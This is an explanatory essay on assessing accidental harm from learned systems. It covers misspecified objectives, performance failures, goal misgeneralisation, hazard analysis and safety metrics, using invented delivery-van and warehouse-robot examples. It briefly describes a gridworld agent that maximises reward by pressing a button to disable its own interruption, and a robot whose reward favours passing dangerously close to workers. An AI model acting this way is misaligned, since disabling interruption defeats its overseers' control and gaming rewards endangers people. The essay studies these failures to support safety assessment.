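# Assessing accidental harm from machine-learning systems: misspecified goals and failures to perform

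## Accidental harm and the two ways a learned system causes it

A learned system is software whose behaviour comes from training on data or reward rather than from hand-written rules. Engineers now build such systems into cars, medical imaging, aircraft electronics and mobile robots, where a bad output can injure someone. Accidental injuries have two broad origins. Either the people responsible trained the system towards the wrong goal, or they chose a sound goal and the system failed to reach it or broke a limit on the way. Anyone who approves a system for a safety-critical use has to consider both, because evidence that rules out one does little to rule out the other.

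### Loss, reward, policy and test set

Two invented systems supply the examples from here on, and all their numbers are invented as well.

One example is a pedestrian detector on a fleet of delivery vans. A camera films the road, and the detector scores each frame from 0 to 1 for the presence of a pedestrian in the van's path. When the score passes a threshold, the van brakes hard without waiting for the driver. The engineers use supervised learning, which the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes as training on data in which every item has a known correct output, called its label. Here the items are video frames and the labels are "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian".

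A loss is a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are. One common choice is the negative logarithm of the score that the model gave to the correct label. For a frame that contains a pedestrian, this loss is 0.11 if the detector gives the label "pedestrian" a score of 0.9, and 2.30 if it gives a score of 0.1. Training makes many small adjustments to the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to reduce the average loss over the training frames. To find out whether the result carries over to new frames, the engineers hold back some labelled frames from training, called the test set, and count the model's errors on them. A good result on the test set is evidence that the detector will work on streets like those in the set, and weaker evidence that it will work on others.

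The other system is a warehouse robot that must deliver goods from shelves to packing stations without coming within 0.5 m of a person. Nobody can label the correct movement for every moment of a working day, so its engineers use reinforcement learning. The robot tries actions, mostly in simulation, and receives a reward, a number that is positive for outcomes the engineers want and negative for outcomes they don't. Training produces a policy, a rule that maps what the robot observes to what it does next, and favours policies that collect a large total reward over time. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) notes that loss and reward do roughly the same job, except that engineers minimise loss and maximise reward. Below, "specified objective" refers to both loss and reward, and "policy" refers to the behaviour of both the detector and the robot.

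### What makes harm accidental

Accidental harm is harm that neither the developer nor the user of a system intended. Harm has its usual engineering sense of injury to people or damage to health, property or the environment. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes an accident as a situation in which a designer had a task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system deployed for it produced harmful and unexpected results.

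Accidental harm does not require a malfunction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a preprint mostly about much larger catastrophes, points out that "accidental" describes what people intended and does not mean that the system acted at random. A warehouse robot that passes 30 cm from a worker because the shortcut saves four seconds may have sensors and motors that all work perfectly.

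Accidental harm excludes misuse, in which a person uses the system for a harmful end against its developer's wishes, and attacks, in which somebody tampers with the system or its inputs. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021) describes an experiment in which researchers made advanced vision systems ignore stop signs by putting a few small stickers on the signs. If mud had the same effect, that would be an accident, even though the weakness in the model might be identical.

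The boundary between accidental and deliberate harm is not always clear. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (International Organization for Standardization, 2022), is a standard for driving functions that depend on sensing the surroundings. It covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse" but excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use. On any sensible reading, foreseeable misuse includes a van driver who stops watching the road because he relies on the van to brake. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) describes intentionality as a spectrum, with negligence and reckless disregard of foreseeable harm somewhere in the middle, and counts doubtful cases as unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary. The same convention works here, so harm caused by a developer's carelessness counts as accidental.

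### Wrong goal or poor performance

A goal is misspecified if the behaviour that scores best on it can be unacceptable. A performance failure occurs when a system does not achieve a soundly specified goal or breaks a constraint, which is a limit it must respect no matter what it would gain by breaking it.

Amodei and colleagues distinguish misspecified goals from failures to perform by asking whether the harm would still occur with perfect learning and infinite data. If so, the objective is at fault. If not, the objective was sound and the problem lies in the data, the model or the learning process.

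Rudner and Toner treat a recruitment tool at Amazon as a real case of a misspecified goal. Engineers trained it to rate CVs from one to five stars, using the CVs of people Amazon had hired before. The company wanted high ratings for strong candidates, but the training rewarded resemblance to past hires, and the model marked down CVs with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". More data of the same kind would have reinforced the problem. (It is unclear how far Amazon used the tool in practice.) A van's pedestrian detector would be a failure to perform if its engineers wrote a sensible loss and labelled every frame correctly but collected few frames at night. It would miss pedestrians after dark, and more night-time data would address the problem.

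Rudner and Toner also distinguish three levels of specification, which help locate the fault. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, the design specification is the objective the designer implements, and the revealed specification is what the system does in use. Amazon's trouble came from a gap between the ideal and design specifications, while the night-time misses come from a gap between the design and revealed specifications.

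### The acceptable-set test

Sienicki and Sienicki give the idea of a misspecified goal a precise form. In slightly simplified notation, let Π be the finite set of feasible policies in a fixed environment, and let S(π) be the score that the specified objective gives to policy π. Let A be the subset of Π that is acceptable by the stated human and safety requirements, and let M be the set of policies with the highest score:

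M = {π ∈ Π : S(π) ≥ S(π′) for every π′ ∈ Π}

The objective has a possible defect when

M ⊈ A

In words: among the policies that the system could follow, does at least one that maximises the specified objective fall outside the acceptable set?

The warehouse robot could follow one of three policies. *Wait* stops whenever there is a person in the aisle and makes 40 deliveries an hour. *Detour* uses another aisle and makes 46. *Squeeze* drives straight past people and makes 52, but comes within 0.5 m of somebody three times an hour. Only *Wait* and *Detour* are acceptable. If the reward counts only deliveries, M contains only *Squeeze*, so the objective fails the test.

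A numerical gap between the specified objective and the true goal does not by itself show that the objective is misspecified. Suppose the warehouse's managers could write down their full evaluation H of each policy, including near-collisions, and that H was 40 for *Wait*, 46 for *Detour* and −100 for *Squeeze*. Suppose the reward was 9, 9.6 and −5. Every number differs, but the reward is 0.1 × H + 5, so it ranks the policies in the same order. Any rescaling of the form S = aH + b, with a positive and the same two constants for every policy, preserves the ranking and therefore the top policy.

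A small gap between S and H does not prove soundness either, unless it is small for every feasible policy. Sienicki and Sienicki show that if S and H share a common scale and never differ by more than ε for any feasible policy, the policy that maximises S scores within 2ε of the best achievable H. Let h be the best policy by H and s the best by S. Then H(h) ≤ S(h) + ε ≤ S(s) + ε ≤ H(s) + 2ε. The condition is demanding because engineers usually compare S and H on behaviours they have already seen, while training searches through behaviours they have not. If H is an average that leaves out the 0.5 m limit, the guarantee does not cover that limit.

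The test identifies a flaw in the objective, but it does not predict that the trained robot will choose *Squeeze*. Training may stop at a policy that earns less reward, or a separate laser scanner may cut the motors before the robot gets close. A reward that ranks *Detour* only slightly above *Squeeze* passes the test, but imperfect training could easily still produce a robot that chooses *Squeeze*.

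In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) draw the line more simply. They built small grid worlds for reinforcement-learning agents, each with a visible reward and a hidden performance function that encodes what the designers want. They call a problem one of robustness if the two functions are identical and one of specification if they differ. This is too strict as a general rule, because a harmless rescaling would count as a difference, but it works in their worlds because they chose each mismatch to matter. In one world, an agent crosses a warehouse through a corridor where, half the time, an interruption freezes it for the rest of the episode. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for every step, and an episode can last 100 steps, so an interrupted run ends at about −100. With a short detour, the agent can press a button that disables the interruption.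 The highest-scoring policy is to press the button, which the designers don't want.

### Incompatible goals

A goal is incompatible if pursuing it as stated conflicts with another requirement or with the interests of people affected. Suppose a video platform trains its recommendation system to keep users watching. The company wants this, and viewing time measures it well. But extremist material holds some users' attention, so the system learns to recommend it. Rudner and Toner treat such platforms as a case of misspecification, assuming that the companies' ideal was engagement without radicalisation. If the ideal was engagement alone, the objective matched it, and the fault lies in the goal itself.

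The acceptable-set test flags both, provided that A includes users' interests as well as the company's. The repair differs, though, because measuring engagement better would make things worse. Instead, somebody has to decide how much engagement to give up.

### How other classifications divide the ground

Safety engineers reached nearly the same division without starting from machine learning. ISO 21448 covers hazards from "functional insufficiencies", and its scope includes both "insufficiencies of specification" and "performance insufficiencies". Here is how this scheme and the others correspond.

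| Scheme | Misspecified goal | Performance failure | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues | Wrong objective function | Bad decisions from poor data or too weak a model | Objective too costly to evaluate often |
| Leike and colleagues | Specification problem | Robustness problem | Nothing |
| ISO | Insufficiency of specification | Performance insufficiency | Nothing within its scope |
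| Arnold and Toner | Specification failure | Robustness failure, in part | Assurance failure |

ISO's notion of specification is wider than a training objective. It applies to the whole vehicle as well as to the electronic parts, so a requirement to brake for "people walking" that omits wheelchair users is insufficient even before any training. The standard explicitly covers emergency intervention systems like the van's brakes, but leaves ordinary faults, such as a broken camera cable, to a separate series, ISO 26262. A warehouse robot is not a road vehicle, so the standard applies to it only by analogy. ISO already lists the 2022 edition as due for revision.

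Arnold and Toner wrote for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, and took their three types of failure from DeepMind's safety team. Their specification failures correspond closely to misspecified goals. Their robustness failures begin with abnormal or unexpected inputs, so they leave out some performance failures, such as a detector missing one pedestrian in fifty on a clear afternoon. They are also broader than performance failures in one respect, because they include deliberate attacks.

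An assurance failure means that people cannot adequately monitor or control a system while it operates. It seems better to treat assurance as a question about safeguards, to ask of both misspecified goals and failures to perform, than as a third way for the learned system itself to go wrong. In one of Arnold and Toner's fictional scenarios, a tanker's vision system raises no alarm before the ship hits debris. This is a failure to perform, and nobody caught it because the crew routinely skipped the human lookout, having found the system so good.

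The remaining category in Amodei and colleagues' scheme can cause harm in either way. Their example is an office-cleaning robot that should ask people whether they have lost something before it throws things away, but cannot ask every time. If its engineers train it on a simple substitute, such as "small objects are rubbish", the goal is misspecified. If they train it on a few real answers and it generalises badly from them, the result is a performance failure.

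A more recent scheme cuts across all of these. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper about severe risks from far more capable systems, separates "misalignment", where a system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, from "mistakes", where the system does not know it is causing harm. The paper uses "knowingly" very broadly, to include learned biases, but the term is still hard to apply to a pedestrian detector. The paper also sets mistakes aside, partly because ordinary safety engineering already makes severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely. "Severe" here means enough to significantly harm humanity. A van hitting one pedestrian falls far short of that, and ordinary safety engineering is most of the defence against it.

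### The case that strains the division

Suppose that at every site where the warehouse robot trained, the packing stations were on floors painted yellow. The reward was specified correctly, and the robot received it only when goods reached a station. At a new site, yellow paint marks a fire exit. The robot still navigates smoothly and keeps its distance from people, but it stacks boxes in front of the exit.

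Goal misgeneralisation is the competent pursuit of an unintended goal in new conditions, even though the specified objective was correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) apply the term only when the system still has the capabilities the intended goal needs, but its behaviour fits some other goal instead. They make no claim about inner desires and require only that the behaviour can be viewed as doing the other task well. A robot that spun on the spot under unfamiliar lighting would instead show an ordinary failure of capability. Competent pursuit of the wrong goal can do more damage than such a failure, as their experiments with simulated agents indicate.

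The blocked exit is a performance failure under the definitions, although it looks like a wrong goal from the outside. Shah and colleagues also class it as a kind of robustness failure. The acceptable-set test gives the same result only if S covers the conditions in which the robot will work. If S covers only the training sites, "go to the station" and "go to the yellow floor" tie for the highest score. Because one of them is unacceptable at the new site, the test would then classify the failure as a misspecified reward. The boundary therefore depends partly on a convention. It is sensible to judge the objective over the operating conditions, meaning the places, weather, users and tasks for which the system is approved.

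The division is still worth keeping because the two failure modes call for different tests and remedies. A test set with the right cases can expose a performance failure, but it cannot expose a misspecified goal if it scores the system by the same faulty measure used in training. The Amazon tool, for example, could have done very well on held-back CVs of past hires. Leike and colleagues saw the same pattern with two standard learning algorithms. In the specification problems, the algorithms learned the visible reward quite well after some tuning but did badly on the hidden performance function. Better learning does not fix a bad objective and may make the problem worse. The remedy is to change the objective or add a constraint that the system cannot trade away. The night-time detector instead needs more night frames, a better camera, or a rule that the vans rely on the system only by day.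 The robot at the fire exit needs more varied training sites, and rewriting its reward would not help.

Classifying an observed accident as a failure of specification, learning or execution takes separate analysis, and Hoffmann's catalogue of six mechanisms of harm can help. Before any accident, the more pressing difficulty is defining the set A. Leike and colleagues could write down their hidden performance function because they had built the worlds themselves. In real applications, they observe, this function exists only implicitly, in the behaviour that the designer hopes to see. Someone has to turn those hopes into stated goals and limits, with the help of hazard analysis, a systematic search for the dangerous states that a system can get into.

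## Writing down the intended goal and the constraints

An assessment begins by listing the harms to prevent, the hazards (dangerous states of the system) that can lead to each harm, the conditions that can trigger each hazard, and the requirements that would remove the hazard or make it rare enough. For the delivery vans, one harm is a serious injury to a pedestrian. A van approaching a pedestrian without braking is a hazard, and low sun shining into the camera can trigger it. One possible requirement is that the detector finds pedestrians as reliably when facing low sun as it does at noon.

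An omission at the start of this chain affects every later step. If nobody lists injuries to people in the car behind as a possible harm, nobody will check for unnecessary braking, and the engineers could approve a detector that makes the car brake at every shadow.

### Two ways to search for hazards

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), from Nancy Leveson's group at MIT, is a top-down method that treats safety as a control problem. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), a trial of ChatGPT as an assistant for STPA, divides the method into five steps. The analyst first names the losses and hazards, then draws the control structure, a diagram of which parts give commands and which send back information. Third, the analyst looks for unsafe control actions. A command can be unsafe because a controller gives it, fails to give it, gives it at the wrong time or ends it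 at the wrong time. The analyst then works out scenarios that could cause each unsafe action, and finally writes requirements in response.

In the van, the command that matters is "brake hard". A first pass might produce this:

| Brake command | Hazard | Possible cause | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent with a pedestrian in the path | Van closes on the pedestrian | Dark clothing at night, few night frames in training | Limit on misses, stated separately for day and night |
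| Present with a clear path | Van stops abruptly in traffic | High score for a person on a poster | Limit on false braking per km |
| Too late | Van cannot stop in time | Score passes the threshold only at close range | Detection before the van reaches its stopping distance |
| Ends too soon | Van rolls on towards the pedestrian | Pedestrian falls, and training frames show only upright people | Braking continues until the van is stationary |

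In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) also identified the first two hazards, but through a workshop on SMIRK, their open-source pedestrian braking system, which runs only in a simulator. They rated a missed pedestrian as more severe, but noted that the driver can still brake. The driver can do almost nothing about "ghost braking", where the car brakes for something other than a pedestrian. To cover both hazards, their top requirement is that the system must brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.

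STPA normally covers the system as it runs. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) extends the control diagram to the development process and tries the result on an emergency braking system. For the van, this would bring the labelling instructions into the analysis, because labellers who skipped people in wheelchairs months before the journey could cause a missed brake command.

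In failure modes and effects analysis, the analyst works in the opposite direction, taking one component at a time, listing the ways it can fail, and tracing each failure up to its effect on the vehicle. For example, a dirty lens blurs the frames, which lowers the detector's scores, so the van does not brake. This works well for finding single faults in cameras, cables and brakes.

It is less good at finding hazards in which no component fails. Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, give the example of a lane-keeping system that accurately measures its distance to an old lane marking that roadworkers have replaced. They also describe a drone, trained by reinforcement learning, that banks left to avoid a collision. That is often a good action, but in a head-on encounter the rules of the air require both aircraft to bank right. Smith and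 colleagues suggest including such accurate but hazardous outputs in the analysis alongside ordinary failure modes. STPA is the better starting point for a learned system because an analyst can ask whether a command is unsafe without first assuming that something broke.

### How a gap in the specification becomes a data requirement

Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, follow one hazard down to the training data. In their hypothetical case, an automated car approaches a row of parked vehicles on a city street, and a pedestrian is about to step out from between two of them.

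The analysts first describe the car's behaviour without assuming a particular technology. The hazardous behaviour is continuing along the lane too fast to stop, and the safety goal is to prevent collisions with vulnerable road users. The analysts then ask why the car might behave this way. It cannot predict the movements of a pedestrian it cannot see, and the underlying cause is that nobody specified that the street contains hidden areas where pedestrians may be standing. The triggering condition is a pedestrian in such an area.

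The engineers repair the vehicle-level specification by adding hidden areas to the description of the world that the car must handle, and by extending the required skill of "responding to vulnerable road users" to cover hidden ones. If learned models do the perceiving and deciding, the training dataset must also contain labelled hidden areas. Nolte and colleagues stress that machine learning did not cause the original gap, since hand-written rules based on the same specification would have had it too.

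The last step applies only to learned systems. According to the National Academies, a set of training examples replaces the written functional specification for each learned component, so engineers have to state how much data they need and along which dimensions it must vary. For the van, a usable requirement might be 3,000 frames in which a parked vehicle hides between 30% and 80% of a pedestrian, with a third of them at night. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) argues that engineers should be able to trace every such requirement back to the safety requirement behind it. Otherwise, someone who later trims the dataset to save money can't tell which frames are needed for safety.

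More data will not help the detector detect a pedestrian hidden behind a parked lorry. If the van brakes at 7 m/s² after a delay of 0.3 seconds, it needs about 7.5 m to stop from 30 km/h and about 18 m from 50 km/h. When a pedestrian steps out 10 m ahead, the van can stop in time from 30 km/h but not from 50 km/h, however good its detector is. Part of the requirement therefore has to fall on the driver, who controls the speed of these vans.

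### Three forms of constraint

The warehouse robot must stay at least 0.5 m from people, but this limit doesn't specify what counts as meeting it. Let D be the number of seconds in one trip that the robot spends less than 0.5 m from a person. The limit can take three forms.

Never violated:

P(D = 0) = 1

Violated with at most a stated probability δ:

P(D > 0) ≤ δ

Bounded on average by a stated amount d:

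E[D] ≤ d

Here P is a probability and E is an average, both taken over all the trips the robot might make. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven formulations, including versions of all three.

Suppose robot A spends 1 second too close to people on every trip, while robot B spends 100 seconds too close on one trip in a hundred and none on the others. Both average 1 second per trip.

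| Limit | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| P(D = 0) = 1 | Fails | Fails |
| P(D > 0) ≤ 0.01 | Fails | Meets |
| E[D] ≤ 1 | Meets | Meets |
| P(D > 10) ≤ 0.001 | Meets | Fails |

*Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes the variant in the last row, which limits the probability that the total exceeds some threshold. It gives the opposite result from the second row. A limit on the average cannot distinguish the two robots, but which one is safer depends on how the harm arises. If any close pass can knock someone over, robot A is worse because it takes that chance on every trip. If the danger is that the robot pins a worker against a shelf, robot B is worse.

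*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) demonstrates the problem with a toy task in which an agent gains one unit of reward and takes one unit of damage each time it moves left. If damage must never exceed 5 units, the best policy takes exactly 5 in every episode. If damage must average at most c units per episode, the best policy moves left with probability c/(1 + c) each time, and the damage varies widely. When c is 5, this implies 10 or more units of damage in about 16% of episodes.

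Average limits remain popular because they have the same mathematical structure as reward, which makes them easier to train with. Wachi and colleagues note that few methods handle the probability form directly. A common substitute limits the average number of time steps in violation, which is never less than the probability of any violation. To keep P(D > 0) at or below 1%, engineers can require an average of at most 0.01 violating steps per trip. Meeting the substitute limit guarantees meeting the original, but the substitute is stricter. With one-second steps, robot B averages 1 violating step per trip, which is 100 times the substitute limit, even though it exactly meets the original. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a similar substitute and also concludes that the two forms are not equivalent.

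An assessor should also check what a claim of "high probability" refers to. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guarantees, with high probability over the randomness of learning, that average cost stays within a limit. Any single run can still exceed that limit.

Most people want to write constraints with the word "never", but a constraint that depends on a learned perception system can't be guaranteed. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe how BMW assessed a system that drives in motorway traffic jams while the driver looks away. They say that no current perception system can meet, with certainty, a requirement such as detecting every pedestrian within 50 m. "Never" suits limits that simple hardware can enforce, such as a cap on the robot's motor speed. The 0.5 m limit depends on learned perception, so it needs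 a probability, and probably a cap on how long any one violation can last.

### A numerical target for the pedestrian detector

The van's detector needs a numerical requirement too. Suppose the fleet may cause at most one serious collision per 100 million km, a van needs to brake for a pedestrian once per 10,000 km, and the driver catches 90% of the detector's misses.

The fleet has 10,000 such encounters over 100 million km. If the detector misses a fraction m of them, there are 10,000 × m misses. The driver catches nine in ten of those misses, which leaves 1,000 × m collisions. For there to be at most one collision, m can be at most 0.001, or 0.1% of encounters.

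In general, let B be the permitted rate of serious collisions per km, λ the rate of encounters per km, r the fraction of misses that the driver catches, and s the fraction of uncaught misses that end in a serious collision. Then

m ≤ B / (λ × (1 − r) × s) = 10⁻⁸ / (10⁻⁴ × 0.1 × 1) = 10⁻³

Werling and colleagues use a formula with the same structure to calculate the rate of injuries. They multiply the rate of a scenario by the probabilities of hazardous behaviour, a collision and an injury. Each input is an assumption, so the accuracy of the result depends on the accuracy of those assumptions.

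| Assumption | Alternative | Permitted miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| The whole budget is for missed pedestrians | Half of it goes to brake faults and other causes | 0.05% |
| One relevant encounter per 10,000 km | One per 2,000 km, on city routes | 0.02% |
| The driver catches 90% of misses | The driver catches 50% | 0.02% |
| Every uncaught miss ends in a serious collision | One in four does | 0.4% |

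The assumption about the driver is the weakest of these. The driver must notice 90% of the pedestrians the detector misses, and those pedestrians are likely to be hard for people to see too. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 encounters happen at night. The detector misses 9 pedestrians at night and 1 by day, which is 0.1% overall. The driver would notice 50% of pedestrians at night and 94% by day, which is about 90% overall. Both averages match the assumptions, yet the driver would fail to catch about 4.6 of the 10 misses, and the fleet would have more than four times as many collisions as it is allowed. Drivers who come to trust the system may also watch the road less, so r can fall after the vans enter service.

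A "miss" here means that the system did not trigger braking early enough in an encounter, so a late detection counts as a miss. SMIRK's requirements allow the detector to miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 m, a limit 70 times higher, but one that applies to single images rather than whole encounters. If misses in successive images were independent, the chance of missing the same person five times in a row would be 0.07⁵, or less than two in a million. They are not independent, because someone in a dark coat can be hard to detect in all five images. Borg and colleagues therefore also required that, in 99% of five-image sequences, the detector miss a pedestrian in at most one image. They adapted most of their thresholds from earlier work rather than calculating them from an acceptable accident rate. That is reasonable for a demonstrator in a simulator but would not be enough for vans on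 a road.

A limit on misses is not enough on its own, because a van that brakes all the time would meet it. The detector also needs a limit on ghost braking, which engineers should state per kilometre because ghost braking can happen when no pedestrian is near. Showing that the fleet meets either limit is a separate statistical problem.

### What the standards and AMLAS require

Under ISO 21448, engineers specify the function, analyse its risks and judge whether each risk is tolerable. If a risk is not tolerable, they look for its triggering conditions and judge how the system responds to them. If the response is unacceptable, they go back and change the function and its requirements. The standard extends this work into operation, so engineers can still add to the lists after the vans are on the road.

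ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles, starts at a lower level, with the requirements for the learned system. As *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) summarises it, engineers should derive these from the system's functional requirements, the safety requirements already allocated to it, a definition of its possible inputs, desired safety properties, safety analyses, and any insufficiencies found in operation. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies the specification to a model that estimates a battery's charge, where the allocated requirements come from ISO 26262, the standard for electrical and electronic faults.

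*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), from the University of York, has a similar starting point but gives more detail on the translation. Engineers first state what the component must do without mentioning any machine-learning metric. In the guidance's example, the component must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing, in their correct position, when the car is 50 m away. Engineers then turn this into requirements they can measure on a model. "Correct position" becomes a rule that the box the model draws around a pedestrian must be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the whole person. AMLAS focuses on supervised learning, though Hawkins and colleagues expect its advice on requirements to help with reinforcement learning too.

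None of these documents explains how to get from one collision per 100 million km to 0.1% per encounter. According to Werling and colleagues, ISO 21448 suggests such a breakdown for highly automated cars but is vague about how to do it, and ISO/PAS 8800 assumes it has already been done. Nolte and colleagues also criticize ISO/PAS 8800 for this and call for more research on how to do the breakdown. AMLAS takes acceptable risk targets as an input and, in its argument for the learned component, explicitly assumes that the allocated requirements are correct. Hawkins and colleagues say the evidence for this assumption belongs in the safety case for the whole system, which is the structured argument that the system is safe enough for its use.

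That division of labour is defensible if somebody does the other half. The criticism also applies less strongly to the vans than to BMW's system. Werling and colleagues argue that when a driver is there as a fallback, engineers can set a failure rate for the whole vehicle and test it on the road. But an assessor who receives only the figure "0.1%" cannot tell that it depends on a driver who catches nine misses in ten, so the assessor should also receive the derivation.

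### Whether the list can be complete

According to Werling and colleagues, no known method is guaranteed to identify every hazard, even for a car that drives only in traffic jams. The problem is worse for learned systems, because engineers often choose machine learning because they cannot fully specify the task. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) describes how ISO 21448 addresses this problem. The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and aims to reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. Nobody can list the unknown ones, so engineers have to search for them through testing and experience on the road.

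One way to shrink the unknown part is to narrow the operating conditions. SMIRK's conditions cover only a single-lane rural road in clear daylight, at no more than 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, yet its safety case was still large. Another way, from Werling and colleagues, is to leave causes out of the first search for dangerous behaviours. Rain, for example, makes a late brake reaction more likely, but it doesn't add a new behaviour to the list, so the analyst can set it aside until later. This keeps the first list short enough for people to check.

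Independent review can give a rough idea of what is missing. The National Academies recommend that several teams write requirements separately, and regard good agreement between the teams as an important sign that the requirements are valid. Borg and colleagues had reviewers inspect SMIRK's requirements individually before meeting. The inspection added two requirements, that the detector must work regardless of a pedestrian's apparent size and that it must work regardless of their appearance. The team also estimated how much work remained using capture-recapture, a technique biologists use to count animals.

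For the vans, suppose one reviewer finds 20 hazards, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's hazards, so a fair guess is that her 15 are half of all hazards, which makes 30 in total. Together they found 25, so about 5 remain. The estimate depends on the reviewers searching independently and on all hazards being equally easy to find. If both reviewers trained at the same company and neither has ever used a wheelchair, the true number is probably higher.

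### Who decides when goals conflict

Suppose the engineers lower the detector's threshold. The miss rate falls from 0.1% to 0.06% per encounter, but ghost braking rises from 1 to 5 events per million km. Over 100 million km, the change prevents 0.4 serious collisions with pedestrians and adds 400 ghost-braking events. If one in 1,000 of these events causes a serious rear-end crash, the change also adds 0.4 of those. The total stays the same, but the harm moves from pedestrians to people in vehicles.

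A hazard analysis cannot determine whether that is an improvement. Hawkins and colleagues say that criteria for acceptable risk can come from the performance of an existing system, from standards, or from stakeholders, including domain experts and users. Pedestrians bear much of the risk but are neither domain experts nor users. BMW's approach requires a "positive risk balance", meaning that switching the system on must reduce risk on average compared with human drivers. A change can meet this requirement even if it shifts harm from one group to another.

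If nobody makes the decision openly, the engineers make it when they pick a model. Borg and colleagues found that the score they used to choose between candidate models already contained the essential trade-offs, and concluded that the whole team had to agree on it. For a fleet on public roads, the team's agreement is not enough. The law sets a minimum. Above that, a named person at the operator who answers for injuries to either group should make the choice, after hearing from people who walk on the routes and people who drive on them. The engineers should calculate the consequences of each threshold and write down the chosen trade-off, so that others can check the training objective against it.

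## Checking a vision system's training objective against the goal

Engineers can train a pedestrian detector towards the wrong goal even though it earns no reward and moves nothing by itself. They express the goal in the loss that training reduces, the labels that define a correct answer, and the metric they use to choose between finished models. Rudner and Toner point out that even ordinary image classification relies on a substitute goal. Engineers want a model that classifies any image correctly, but they train one to make the fewest mistakes on a particular set of labelled images. This often works well, but it works badly if some mistakes are much more dangerous than others, or if the labels record something slightly different from what the engineers need to know.

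### What cross-entropy leaves out

Cross-entropy is the average, over all training frames, of the negative-logarithm loss described earlier. Let yᵢ be 1 if frame i contains a pedestrian and 0 if it doesn't, and let pᵢ be the detector's score. Then

L = −(1/N) × Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

The formula doesn't depend on where the pedestrian is. A score of 0.1 adds 2.30 to the sum whether the person is 10 m or 80 m ahead of the van. A score of 0.9 for an empty road also adds 2.30.

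With perfect learning and unlimited data, this would do little harm. The detector with the lowest cross-entropy would score each frame with the true probability that it contains a pedestrian, and the engineers could allow for the danger by setting a low braking threshold. Real networks have limited capacity and data, so they make errors, and the loss affects which ones. Suppose one network gives the correct label a score of 0.6 on 100 frames with near pedestrians and 0.9 on 900 frames with far ones. Its average loss is 0.146. Another network scores 0.95 on the near frames and 0.8 on the far ones, for an average of 0.206. Training favours the first network, even though it gives the correct label a much lower score when pedestrians are close to the van. Multiplying the loss on near frames by 10 would make training favour the second network.

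Unweighted cross-entropy passes Amodei and colleagues' perfect-learning test, but it can still fail the acceptable-set test, which considers only policies the system could follow.

### How average precision ranks detectors

Engineers usually compare finished detectors by a different number. Suppose the van's detector draws a box around each pedestrian it finds and gives the box a score. Separate software brakes for boxes in the van's path. A box is correct if it lies close enough to a labelled pedestrian. Precision is the share of boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of pedestrians the detector finds. Lowering the score threshold adds boxes, which tends to raise recall and lower precision.

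Average precision (AP) summarises this trade-off. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, define it as

AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) × Pₙ

where Rₙ and Pₙ are the recall and precision at the nth threshold. Here is the calculation for a detector that draws five boxes in a scene with four pedestrians.

| Boxes counted, highest score first | Latest box | Precision | Recall | Added to AP |
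|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | Correct | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | Wrong | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 4 | Correct | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 5 | Wrong | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0 |

The total is 0.69. The detector never finds the fourth pedestrian, which lowers AP by the same amount whether that person is in front of the van or 80 m away. AP also combines many thresholds, but the van will use only one.

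Suppose the engineers have two candidate detectors and a test set with 100 near pedestrians, all in the van's path, and 900 far ones.

| Detector | Near pedestrians missed | Far pedestrians missed | Recall overall | Recall on near pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 97% | 90% |
| B | 1 | 59 | 94% | 99% |

Detector A has the better overall recall, but it misses ten times as many of the people the van is about to hit. If missing someone nearby is w times as bad as missing someone far away, A's weighted errors total 10w + 20 and B's total w + 59. B is better whenever w is more than 39/9, or about 4.3. A lower value of w is hard to defend, because the detector will get many more chances to find someone who is still 80 m away.

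### Weighting errors by danger

Several research groups have built this kind of weighting into detection metrics. Ceccarelli and Montecchi calculate three values for each object: its distance from the car, the closest it will come if both keep their current velocity, and the time until it gets there. Each value x becomes a score of 1 − x²/Z², or zero if that is negative, where Z is a cut-off that the analyst chooses. They combine the three scores into one weight:

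κ = 1 − (1 − κ_d)(1 − κ_r)(1 − κ_t)

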